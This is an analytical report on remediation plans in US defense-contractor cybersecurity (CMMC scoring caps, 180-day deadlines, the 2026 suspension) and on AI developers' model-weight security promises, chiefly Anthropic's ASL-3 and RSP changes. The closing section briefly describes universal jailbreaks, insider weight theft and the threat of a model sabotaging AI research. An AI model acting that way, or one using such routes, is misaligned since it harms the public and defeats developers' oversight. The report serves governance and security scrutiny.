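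No court decided whether the allegations were true. Penn State told a local news outlet that it settled to avoid costly litigation and was not admitting wrongdoing (*Penn State to Pay $1.25M to Settle Claims It Failed to Comply*). The case shows that the government will pursue a contractor over the dates it promised, but not how late or careless a contractor must be to break the law.

The Penn State case also shows how much this kind of enforcement depends on insiders. Matthew Decker, a former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory, brought the lawsuit in 2022 and received $250,000 of the settlement. Someone in his position could know whether anyone was doing the work in a plan, but an official who saw only a total score and a future date would have had trouble telling a serious plan from an abandoned one.

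The settlement may not deter a large contractor. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Allegations of a Litany of Lyin* (2024) that the agreement did not mention restitution, unlike nearly all the department's earlier cybersecurity settlements of this kind. The firm suggested that financial damage might have been harder for the government to prove because there was no breach. If so, a contractor that neglects its plan may face a modest penalty as long as nobody steals anything, even though the plan is meant to prevent theft. Legal liability also comes late. Penn State settled about six years after the conduct at issue began.

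### The no-plans rule of 2020

The interim rule that created the posted scores also introduced the first version of CMMC. The department had announced the program in 2019 to move away from what it called a "self-attestation" model of security. Contractors would need an assessment at the level specified in the contract, and the department would phase in this requirement over five years. A contractor that had not met every security requirement at that level could not pass, even with a plan to meet the rest.

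For a time, the department had two opposite policies. Under the posted-score system, a company could win a contract with any score as long as it gave a date for reaching 110, but under CMMC it would fail if it missed a single requirement.

The record since 2017 gave the department good reasons for a strict rule. Contractors had already been given two years to meet the standard, and the 2019 audit found basic safeguards still missing after the deadline. Without plans to review, officials would not have to judge whether a promised date was realistic or check later whether the company had met it. The rule also gave companies a reason to finish the work before the award, while they still had a contract to win. After the award, the government might hesitate to stop work over a late repair, as OPM had hesitated to shut down its unauthorized systems.

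Strict compliance also protects information from the first day of a contract, whereas a company that only promises to encrypt its laptops in six months may receive sensitive drawings right away.

Contractors were raising practical objections to perfect compliance before CMMC. According to one question in the department's 2020 FAQ, the contract clause seemed to require "100% compliance all the time", which almost never exists in practice. The question gave three examples. A company may be unable to add an automatic screen lock to a computer that runs a production line. Repairing some equipment may interrupt work critical to the customer. An urgent security patch can put a company out of compliance because the standard requires government-validated encryption and the patched version has not yet been validated.

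The patch example is the most awkward for a rule without plans, because the company would have to choose between leaving a known flaw open and installing a fix that made it fail a requirement. The department had said that, under the clause, companies could handle such cases through plans of action, documented exceptions or approved alternatives. CMMC's first version removed the option of passing with a plan.

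Cost was a separate objection. Contractors had complained about it in 2015, and the small company in the 2019 audit gave it as the reason for having no multi-factor login. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of new security equipment over many contracts, but a machine shop with one defense customer may leave the market instead. An all-or-nothing rule would also deny the contract both to a company scoring −50 and to a shop scoring 109 that had only failed to set a rule on reusing identifiers.

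The department received about 750 public comments on the interim rule as a whole and began an internal review in March 2021. In November it announced a revised program that again allowed plans but now limited what they could cover and how long they could last. Its stated goals included enforcing security standards and ensuring accountability "while minimizing barriers to compliance". The second goal comes closest to explaining the return of plans, since a company that could finish its last few requirements within months no longer had to lose a contract over them.

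The change came a year into the planned five-year phase-in, too early to tell whether contractors would respond to the strict rule by finishing the work, leaving defense contracting or pressing assessors to overlook small gaps.

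## CMMC: caps on unfinished requirements and the 180-day deadline

When the Defense Department allowed plans back into CMMC, it limited which requirements a contractor could leave unfinished, how many, and for how long. The program rule that set those limits took effect in December 2024. On November 10, 2025, a companion rule began to make CMMC a condition of defense contracts. In July 2026 the department suspended the next phase, in which outside assessors would have checked many contractors' scores and repairs. The limits still apply, but most contractors now check their own compliance with them.

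### Which requirements can wait

CMMC has three levels. Level 1 is for companies that hold only federal contract information, which is nonpublic but less sensitive than the engineering data and specifications covered by Level 2. Level 1 requires 15 basic safeguards. *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* (32 CFR 170.21), the section of the regulations that governs plans, prohibits them at Level 1, so a company must have all 15 safeguards in place to pass.

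Level 2 uses the 110 requirements in NIST's standard for contractors. A contractor that has not finished them all can still pass for the time being if it meets three conditions:

- Its score divided by 110 is at least 0.8.
- No requirement in its plan is worth more than one point. The only exception is for a contractor that encrypts its sensitive information with a product that lacks federal validation, which costs three points.
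- Its plan contains none of six named requirements: controlling connections to outside systems, controlling what appears on public systems, keeping a system security plan, escorting visitors, logging physical access, and managing physical access.

CMMC uses the same five-, three- and one-point deductions from 110 as the scores contractors have posted since 2020. A contractor must score at least 88, which is 80 percent of 110, so it can lose no more than 22 points. The table assumes that the unfinished one-point requirements are not among the six that contractors can never postpone.

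| Unfinished requirements | Score | Score divided by 110 | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 22 one-point requirements | 88 | 0.80 | Conditional status |
| 23 one-point requirements | 87 | 0.79 | No status |
| Encryption without federal validation and 19 one-point requirements | 88 | 0.80 | Conditional status |
| Encryption without federal validation and 20 one-point requirements | 87 | 0.79 | No status |
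| One five-point requirement | 105 | 0.95 | No status |
| Visitor escorts only (one point) | 109 | 0.99 | No status |

A contractor without a current security plan does not get a score. According to the *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, the assessment cannot be completed without that plan.

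The other five named requirements are worth only one point each, so the second condition alone would have allowed contractors to postpone them. All five come from the basic safeguards of Level 1. The remaining Level 1 safeguards are worth three or five points, which already keeps them out of a plan. A Level 2 contractor therefore cannot postpone anything that a Level 1 contractor must have in place.

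Level 3 is for contractors on high-priority programs that face sophisticated attackers. It adds 24 requirements, each worth one point, and again the contractor needs at least 80 percent. It must therefore meet at least 20 and can leave at most four to a plan. Seven of the 24 can't be left to a plan, including a security operations center, a cyber incident response team and a plan for supply chain risks. The contractor must also hold a final Level 2 certification from an outside assessor before it seeks Level 3, so it must finish all Level 2 work first.

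### Why the rule caps both number and importance

A minimum score alone would let some dangerous gaps through, because a contractor missing four five-point requirements would still score 90, two points above the minimum. If the only limit were on the importance of unfinished requirements, a contractor could leave dozens of one-point requirements unfinished. With both limits, a contractor can postpone up to a fifth of the requirements, but only those the department considers minor.

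The 80 percent threshold is stricter than it sounds because a contractor may lose only 22 points, about 7 percent of the 313 it would lose if it met none of the requirements.

The caps change the order in which Harbor Records, with its invented defense contract and score of 101, has to fix its gaps. A company with the same score but nine one-point gaps can receive a conditional status, provided none of the nine is on the list of exclusions. Harbor Records can't, because two of its three gaps are worth more than one point. It has to fix the removable media and mobile device gaps first, and can then leave the rule on reusing identifiers to a plan. A contractor that wants to bid soon therefore has a strong reason to fix its most dangerous gaps before its easiest ones.

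The weights are the same for every contractor, which is an obvious limitation. A one-point gap may be serious on one company's network, and several small gaps may help an intruder more together than separately. Under NIST's framework for federal systems, an official is supposed to consider such risks before signing. CMMC replaces that judgment with a rule that officials under pressure cannot bend case by case. This tradeoff is easier to defend given that five Defense Department officials approved systems without reviewing the required documents on their cloud services.

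A sharp threshold also puts pressure on whoever does the scoring. A contractor at 87 is one point short, and an assessor can often doubt whether a requirement is met. A contractor that scores itself has to resolve that doubt against its own interest.

### Conditional status and the single closeout

A contractor that meets the three conditions receives a conditional status, which is enough to win a contract. It then has 180 days to finish every item in its plan and pass a closeout assessment covering only those items. The deadline is the same whether an item requires writing a procedure or replacing equipment. The section on plans does not provide for an extension.

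The type of status determines who does the closeout. A contractor that assessed itself at Level 2 repeats the self-assessment for the unfinished items. If a contractor has a third-party certification instead, an accredited or authorized assessment organization must do the closeout. At Level 3, the government's assessment center does it.

Suppose Harbor Records hires an outside assessor and receives a conditional status on March 1, 2027. That status lasts through August 28. By then, the company must have finished the repairs and the assessor must have entered a final closeout result in the department's database. If the company books the assessor too late, its status expires even though it has closed the gaps.

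The Department of War also lets an assessor finalize a closeout only once during the 180 days. If Harbor Records' assessor does so on June 1 and one requirement is still unmet, the company immediately loses its conditional status and the remaining 88 days, and has to start again with a new assessment. This discourages contractors from asking for a closeout before they have tested their own repairs. OPM had trouble documenting that kind of testing after its breach.

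The certification rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the outside assessor to record the result for each part of each requirement and list the files used as evidence. For each file, the record includes a hash, a string of characters computed from the contents. If someone later changes the file, the hash no longer matches. An inspector general who doubts a repair could check whether the contractor is showing the same evidence that the assessor saw. Auditors at VA had no such way to check evidence when they and the department disagreed over how many closures had proper documents.

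A contractor that passes the closeout receives a final status, which the Department of Defense says lasts three years from the date of the conditional status. Using a plan therefore gains Harbor Records no extra time, and it would be covered until March 2030 whether it finished its repairs in April or in August. It must also affirm its compliance every year, or the assessment lapses.

### What happens on day 181

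Under CMMC, conditional status expires automatically unless the contractor produces a successful closeout. At OPM, by contrast, unauthorized systems kept running unless the director shut them down, which never happened.

If a solicitation or contract requires a CMMC status, a contracting officer may not award the contract, exercise an option or extend the work unless the contractor's status is current. An expired status is not current, and under the acquisition rule in the Federal Register (2025), neither is an unexpired one if the contractor's compliance has changed since the assessment.

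The effect of automatic expiry on a contract already under way is less certain. The department says that "standard contractual remedies" apply, but officials must decide whether to use them, and an official who needs a missile part may hesitate. Expiry is most effective when the contractor has another award or option coming up.

The deadline has another weakness. The section on plans sets no waiting period after a conditional status expires and does not limit how many a contractor can hold in a row. The money and time required probably discourage most contractors from starting again with an outside assessor. A contractor that assesses itself could enter a new assessment with the same gap in the plan and receive another 180 days with much less effort. This would resemble re-dating, although the old and new assessments would both be on record.

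### Open gaps without a deadline

The 180-day limit applies to gaps found in an assessment. For problems that arise after a requirement is in place, a contractor can use an operational plan of action, which has no fixed deadline.

Suppose Harbor Records encrypts all its staff's phones in March, and an update in August breaks the encryption on some of them. The company can put the repair into an operational plan. If an assessor examines the phones in September and marks the requirement as unmet, the gap belongs in a plan of action and milestones instead. But the requirement is worth three points, too many for such a plan, so the company gets no CMMC status.

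If the assessor accepts the problem as a temporary deficiency, CMMC's scoring rules count the requirement as met, provided the contractor is handling the deficiency properly in an operational plan, with reviews and visible progress toward a fix. Otherwise, the company could lose the contract over the broken phones.

CMMC needs a rule like this because contractors' systems change every week. The definition of a temporary deficiency gives the example of an urgent patch to encryption software that the government has not yet validated. The same case was a problem under the 2020 rule, which allowed no plans.

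But an operational plan has no 180-day deadline and no limit on how important an unfinished requirement can be, so contractors have a reason to prefer it. The main barrier to using it for everything is that the requirement must once have been in place. An outside assessor can test that claim by asking for old settings, logs or test results, while a contractor that assesses itself has to judge its own evidence.

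### How contractors have used plans so far

There appears to be no public count of conditional statuses, or of how many contractors closed their gaps within 180 days. The Department of War tells contractors that it won't publish a list of companies and their results, which is understandable because attackers could use it to choose targets. The department could avoid that risk by publishing only totals, such as the number of conditional statuses issued each quarter and the share that became final.

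The best available figures come from one assessment firm, Lazarus Alliance, whose *How Common Are CMMC POA&Ms?* (2026) covers 47 Level 2 assessments that the firm completed between January 2025 and June 2026. In 35 of them (74 percent), at least one requirement went into a plan. The median among those 35 was three items, far below the 22 that the score allows. If these contractors are typical, the cap on the number of unfinished requirements rarely matters, and the main constraint is the limit on how important those requirements can be.

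The firm's list of the most common items is hard to reconcile with the rule. Gaps in multi-factor login come first, but they lose a contractor at least three points and have no exception like the one for encryption, so the rule doesn't allow them in a plan for conditional status. The firm may have counted every finding that a contractor wrote a plan for, including those that prevented a conditional status. In that case, 74 percent is too high as a measure of how often contractors used plans to pass.

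Lazarus Alliance also writes that contractors that gave each repair an owner, a due date and an evidence package moved to final status "reliably", while those that put off the work or had weak evidence took longer. The firm does not say how many missed the deadline. It sells these assessments, and its clients volunteered for them before most contracts required them, so those clients were probably better prepared than contractors in general.

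### What the Pentagon suspended in July 2026

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase I, from November 2025, relied mostly on self-assessments. In Phase II, from November 10, 2026, many companies with sensitive information would have needed certification from an outside assessor to compete. Level 3 assessments would have followed in November 2027, and the rules would have covered all applicable contracts from November 2028.

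On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase II and all later milestones. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blames the program for "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, set up a task force to review the whole program within 60 days.

The suspension also applied to contracts that already required outside assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that contracting officers had to remove third-party and Level 3 requirements from open solicitations as soon as practicable, and from existing contracts by the next option or scheduled administrative change.

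Contractors must still protect sensitive information under the contract clause, meet NIST's standard and submit self-assessments. The government continues to assess selected companies itself. Contractors can still choose to hire outside assessors, and a prime contractor may prefer a subcontractor that has done so.

The suspension did not change the section on plans of action. A contractor must still score itself at 88 or higher to get a status, and it still has 180 days to finish any remaining requirements. Summit 7's *A CMMC Pause Deep‑Dive Review with Brett Cox*, a podcast from a security company that works with defense contractors, describes the 88-point minimum as enough by itself to shrink the pool of eligible suppliers. The earlier system of posted scores had no such minimum.

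The suspension did remove the planned check on those scores. Under Phase II, someone outside the company would have decided whether each requirement was met, whether a problem was really temporary and whether the repairs worked. Now the company can make all three decisions itself, choose which gaps go into its plan and certify six months later that it has closed them. Its main reasons to be honest are the possibility of a government assessment and liability under the False Claims Act. In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, Ramish and Prince (2026) warn that the pause may increase that liability.

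Past self-reports give little reason for confidence. The inspector general found basic safeguards missing at defense contractors in 2019, and a second review in 2022 found that all ten research contractors it examined had violated NIST's standard, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

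### Whether there were too few assessors

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* that a shortage of assessors was one reason for the pause. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* had already found in March 2026 that the department had not identified all the outside factors that could delay the program or decided how to deal with them. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* put the number of contractors that needed a Level 2 certification at about 80,000.

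The department described the problem as roughly 100,000 companies and 100 assessors, which is misleading because the second number seems to count firms rather than individual assessors. CSIS reported that there were 92 approved assessment organizations with 633 certified assessors by late 2025.

McLaughlin and Rishikof (2026), in *Rulemaking by Memo*, argue that there was no shortage of assessors and that assessors were waiting for customers. They use monthly counts from the Cyber AB, the body that accredits CMMC assessors. New Level 2 certifications rose from 123 in November 2025 to 279 in June 2026, for a total of 1,666. McLaughlin and Rishikof calculate that assessors working at half capacity could have issued about 2,939 in those months.

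Early demand exceeded the department's expectations. Its 2024 rule projected 135 third-party assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. McLaughlin and Rishikof compare the actual total with a higher first-year projection of about 500 companies, which the program had also passed by June.

But spare capacity before a requirement starts doesn't show that there will be enough afterward. Certifications last three years, so keeping 80,000 contractors certified would take about 2,200 assessments a month. The half-capacity estimate had reached just over 400 a month by mid-2026, which puts full capacity at only about 800 or 900. The number of assessors was growing, but capacity would have had to more than double by November 2028, when the full requirement would have taken effect. Neither the department's ratio nor the critics' count shows whether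 that was achievable.

The assessor shortage especially affects plans, because a contractor with a conditional status needs an assessor twice in 180 days. If every assessor is booked for seven months, a company that has made all its repairs will still lose its status. Waivers could have helped, but CSIS reports that GAO warned relying on them would undermine the program's purpose. A narrower solution would have been to pause the 180-day deadline once a contractor had finished its repairs and requested a closeout.

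### What the pause saves contractors

The Small Business Administration estimated that compliance would cost a small contractor about $593,800 if it needed a third-party assessment and about $388,600 if it could assess itself. McLaughlin and Rishikof point out that the pause leaves the $388,600 in place, because contractors still have to implement the requirements. By these figures, the pause saves about $205,000, or a third of the total.

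The Defense Department's estimate of assessment costs was lower. It expected a small company to spend about $102,000 on its first Level 2 certification, with about $31,000 going to the assessment organization and the rest to preparing documents, taking part in the assessment and affirming compliance. The department left out the cost of the safeguards, reasoning that contractors with sensitive information should have had them since 2017.

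That is fair to the contractors that did the work. But a company that had been posting low scores for years saw its unfinished requirements threaten its business for the first time under CMMC, and it saw the whole bill as a cost of CMMC. The earlier policy of accepting plans without a deadline helped create this problem, because companies could put off the spending for years and then faced much of it at once when the caps arrived.

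Some of the burden also fell on companies that may not have needed Level 2. The department had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, but prime contractors often required Level 2 of subcontractors that did not handle sensitive information, in case the prime contractors had to share some with them later. Such a company has to meet 110 safeguards instead of 15, and it may have to pay for them before it wins any work. CSIS suggests loans or grants for the initial costs and clearer limits on what prime contractors can demand. Either would help small suppliers while keeping independent checks.

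### Objections to the suspension

Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB defended its industry-led model but supported lower costs, less duplicate paperwork and more consistent interpretation of the requirements. Because the Cyber AB's role depends on the assessments, its agreement that they need work is more informative than its defense of them.

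McLaughlin and Rishikof also argue that the department legally needs public notice and comment to change the two CMMC rules, because it adopted them through that process. They concede that the department can probably slow down a phased schedule. But its memoranda of July 13 also ordered officials to strike requirements from existing contracts and to grant no waivers during the review. They consider the ban on waivers the clearest conflict with the program rule, which lets certain senior officials decide on waivers case by case. They also fault the memoranda for discussing the burden on companies without mentioning China, Russia or espionage.

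The department's response to its critics is reasonable on the schedule but weaker on the contracts. Even if a court agreed with the critics, the ruling might help only the companies that sued.

The regulation itself sets the 88-point minimum, the list of exclusions and the 180-day deadline for plans. If McLaughlin and Rishikof are right, the department can't loosen any of them with another memorandum. It would have to propose a change, publish its reasons and answer comments.

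### What the task force has proposed

The department asked contractors to comment by August 14, 2026, including on which of NIST's requirements do most to reduce risk. The answers could affect plans even if the section on plans stays the same. Moving a requirement from three points to one would let contractors postpone it, and dropping minor requirements would leave fewer that they could postpone.

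On September 9, two days before the 60-day review was due to end, Davies said staff were still reading more than 1,100 responses totaling over 10,000 pages. More than half the respondents favored the pause and some reform, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Davies also said she wanted to replace "point-in-time assessments" with something more continuous, but didn't explain how this would work. Continuous checks could show that a repair was late, or that a closed gap had reopened, without waiting for the next assessment. They would also make it harder to decide when a 180-day period begins, since new gaps would appear all the time.

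Universities that do defense research asked, through their technology association, for more adaptable requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

Internal summaries of the responses complicate the department's case. Federal News Network obtained an account of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry, and Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* summarizes its reporting. Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some cited the cost of outside assessments, but most of the other expenses come from the security requirements, which the pause did not change.

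Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps. The simpler steps are to give assessors more consistent guidance, mark sensitive information more clearly and explain which systems need protection. Others, such as giving credit for work done under other security frameworks or moving to a newer version of NIST's standard, would take longer. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form.

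One of the longer-term options would change how long contractors have to fix certain gaps under these plans. The summary by Hive Systems does not specify which gaps or whether contractors would get more or less time. There is a case for both, since six months is generous for writing a rule on reusing identifiers but may be too short for replacing equipment on a production line. Different deadlines would fit the work better, but they would give contractors a reason to describe easy repairs as hard ones.

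The department had approved none of these options by October 30. Unless it changes the rule, the existing caps will remain, contractors will still have 180 days to close their gaps, and in most cases no one outside the company will check that they have.

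## AI developers' promised security upgrades from 2023 to 2026

AI developers have largely written their own rules for when they must better protect their model weights. From 2023, several published policies that call for stronger security once a model becomes dangerous enough. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also publishes dated security goals and a log of changes to them, so outsiders can compare some of its promises with the results. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have their own frameworks, and each company's record has to be assessed separately.

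### RAND's five security levels

A promise of strong security means little unless it specifies which attackers the security should stop. In a report on securing model weights, RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, proposed five security levels based on the attacker. Security level 1 (SL1) is meant to stop amateurs, SL2 professionals looking for easy targets, SL3 cybercrime groups and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of the most capable state hackers, and SL5 those hackers' highest-priority operations.

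RAND concentrated on weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to abuse. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but running a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or pieces of words. The files take up terabytes, so a company is more likely to notice someone copying them than to stop an engineer from remembering a design. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

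The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at leading AI companies. They identified 38 ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The estimates are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. A company that reaches a given security level therefore still doesn't know how often a real attacker would succeed.

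Parts of RAND's higher security levels take years to build. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that the necessary measures could take five years. They include hardware that decrypted weights never leave, and completely isolated networks for training and research. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a later attempt to turn RAND's top level into requirements, starts with work that organizations must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. A developer that starts this work only when a model proves dangerous will finish too late, and CMMC's 180 days would be far too short for it.

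### What Anthropic promised before May 2025

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic had to apply its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when a model reached a capability threshold, rather than by a set date. The threshold was whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard and differs from RAND's SL3.

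A capability trigger has an advantage over a fixed deadline because it takes effect sooner if models improve faster than expected. But the company has to notice that a model has crossed the threshold and have the protections ready by then.

In October 2024 Anthropic described 17 groups of security controls that it planned for ASL-3. For example, employees would need a colleague's approval to access the model weights, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders. Anthropic called the descriptions "non-binding" and said that many of the controls were already in place, but did not say which. The planned fix is the only field that could be filled in from this list on the form that Harbor Records used for its unread logs. The owner, the resources and every date would be blank.

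### The narrowing of the standard

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had or could request access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

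Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat at this level involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal the weights. At a second threshold, for models that can do AI research, the company was worried about sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't require theft.

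Critics answered on online forums that a thief might take the weights for commercial reasons and the model could then spread widely. This is a serious objection to the first argument, because once somebody posts stolen weights online, anyone can use the model without safeguards. The critics also pointed out that ASL-3 had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, so Anthropic should have judged the standard against the most capable model it would cover. Criminal hackers, whom the standard still had to stop, often get in by taking over an employee's account.

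The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had not met the wider standard and lowered it for that reason. This is possible but unproven. The company may have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, and its changelog doesn't discuss the timing. If Anthropic did fall short, the change closed the gap by lowering the standard, without improving security. When a federal official accepts a risk, the original finding at least stays in the assessment report.

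### What Anthropic had finished at activation

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it had not established that the model needed the standard but could not rule it out. The company had added more than 100 security controls. An employee who wanted access to the model's weights now had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. These requirements also make a hijacked account less useful to an outside hacker, which partly answers the critics.

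The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, an intruder would need a little over two days to copy them at 10 megabytes per second, but about 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the company far longer to notice. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to become tight enough "over time", but gave no target rate or date.

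Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security, and it reported 5.2 percent, counting "security-adjacent" roles. The ASL-3 standard also required plans for audits. Outside auditors had already reviewed the initial design and suggested important improvements, but the activation report does not describe those improvements.

The report ends its discussion of security with a list of continuing work, starting with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Anthropic therefore declared the standard met while some controls still had exceptions, in effect granting itself provisional credit. The report does not give the number of exceptions, their severity or a deadline for closing them. A second item, better metrics to ensure that staff resolve exceptions on time, suggests that the company tracked them internally. It may have had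 a proper plan of action that it chose not to publish.

### Whether cloud providers were insiders

Anthropic runs its models in other companies' data centers, and in November 2025 this led to a dispute about what it had promised. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, noted that the list of attackers in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) included corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all hosted Claude. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's staff could physically access the machines and extract the weights without much difficulty.

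Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He later said that the May 2025 change addressed the concern. Another Anthropic employee also considered the scenario out of scope. On that reading, a cloud provider's employees and executives could count as "insiders", and those with access to the machines as sophisticated insiders.

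Habryka had asked several people with security backgrounds and found nobody outside Anthropic who read the word that way. He estimated that this definition excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. The staff member doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights, but the policy's definition referred to access to the systems that process them, a broader category.

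Habryka's complaint was about Anthropic's promise. He did not think the company's choice was especially reckless, and he estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three hosts would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year. The Defense Department had a similar problem in 2017, when "implemented" could mean either a working safeguard or a planned one. The Anthropic employee was not certain of his own reading and said he would push for a clearer definition in the next version. He had also come to doubt that a policy should be this specific.

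### A control that was off for eleven months

ASL-3 also includes protections against misuse, and one of these failed for almost a year. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August 2026 risk report. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account, describes the report in detail. From May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3, until April 2026, contractors who rated the models' answers used the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people had this access, over roughly 133 million exchanges.

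The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. Nobody stole weights through this gap. A plan of action can list only the gaps that somebody has found. Harbor Records knew that nobody was reading its logs, but Anthropic could not have listed this gap because it believed its filters were running.

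### What the 2026 policy changed

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, lists keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 among the company's own plans. SL4 appears only in the industry recommendations.

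The difference between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself matters most for more dangerous models. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Its own plan for such models is to extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use. It recommends the same SL4 standard for models that can automate AI research, but its own plan for those is security research projects, closer monitoring, tests of its models and safeguards, and published risk reports. Neither plan has a date for reaching SL4.

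Under the definitions used for federal systems, the difference between SL4 and ASL-3 would be a known gap without a plan. It most resembles an accepted vulnerability under FedRAMP's 2026 rules, since the company openly describes the weakness but doesn't promise to fix it by a specific date.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that one company cannot make the world safe by pausing to build stronger protections, because if others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the company's announcement, Anthropic also cited RAND's judgment that robust protection against state attackers is "currently not possible" and would need help from the national security community.

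The policy now requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security and other areas. Anthropic describes these as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and says it will publicly grade its progress. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted in principle having goals alongside commitments, but objected that the company was left with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models, and thought those that remained weren't binding.

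Anthropic is more honest when it sets a goal it expects to meet than when it makes a commitment it expects to break, but failure now has weaker consequences. Under the old policy, the company was not supposed to proceed with a model that needed stronger security until that security was in place. Under the new one, it must report a missed goal in its next risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to proceed. The company does promise to delay in two situations, both of which depend on what it knows about its competitors: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors at that level can show strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them.

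### How the dated goals turned out

By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had finished or retired seven goals with target dates. The table draws on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), which archives the earlier wording and dates.

| Goal | First target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on data retention | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Logged as complete April 2 |
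| Study how work would run under extreme security, Phase 1 | May 15, 2026 | Moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Logged as complete July 8 |
| Build a prototype that verifies which weights produced an output | September 30, 2026 | Finished September 30 |
| Check training and behavior against Claude's published principles | October 1, 2026 | Retired October 19, partly done |
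| Automate the search for jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6 |

Three of the seven goals clearly met their original deadlines. Two more appear in the log one day and seven days after theirs, though the work may have been finished earlier. This record is respectable compared with OPM's overdue plans, but it covers only seven goals, only three of which concern security, and Anthropic graded them all itself.

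The extreme-security study comes closest to a plan of action. Anthropic wanted to find out what its work would look like on isolated networks with matching physical security. Phase 1 was to produce an inventory of the necessary components and a first estimate of costs and timelines. On May 5, ten days before the deadline, the company postponed it by 138 days. It wanted the staff for more immediate security improvements and had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

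The archive shows both dates and the reason for the change, so the delay remains visible, as OMB intended with its 2001 rules. A summary of goals met by their current dates would count the project as on time. The public entry lacks two of the usual fields, the owner and the resources.

In October Anthropic reported that it had built test environments to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and had begun implementing the controls in its inventory. It had passed over the corresponding physical security work "in favor of other work". It also made a new promise to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", but set no date.

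The output verification project is the clearest case of a security promise kept on time. Anthropic set the date in April and had a working prototype by September 30. The prototype checks that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, so an attacker who secretly altered or swapped the model would risk detection. While building it, the company began to sign all the text fragments that pass through its internal systems, which exposed one rare, harmless error. The technique protects against tampering but would not stop a thief from copying the weights.

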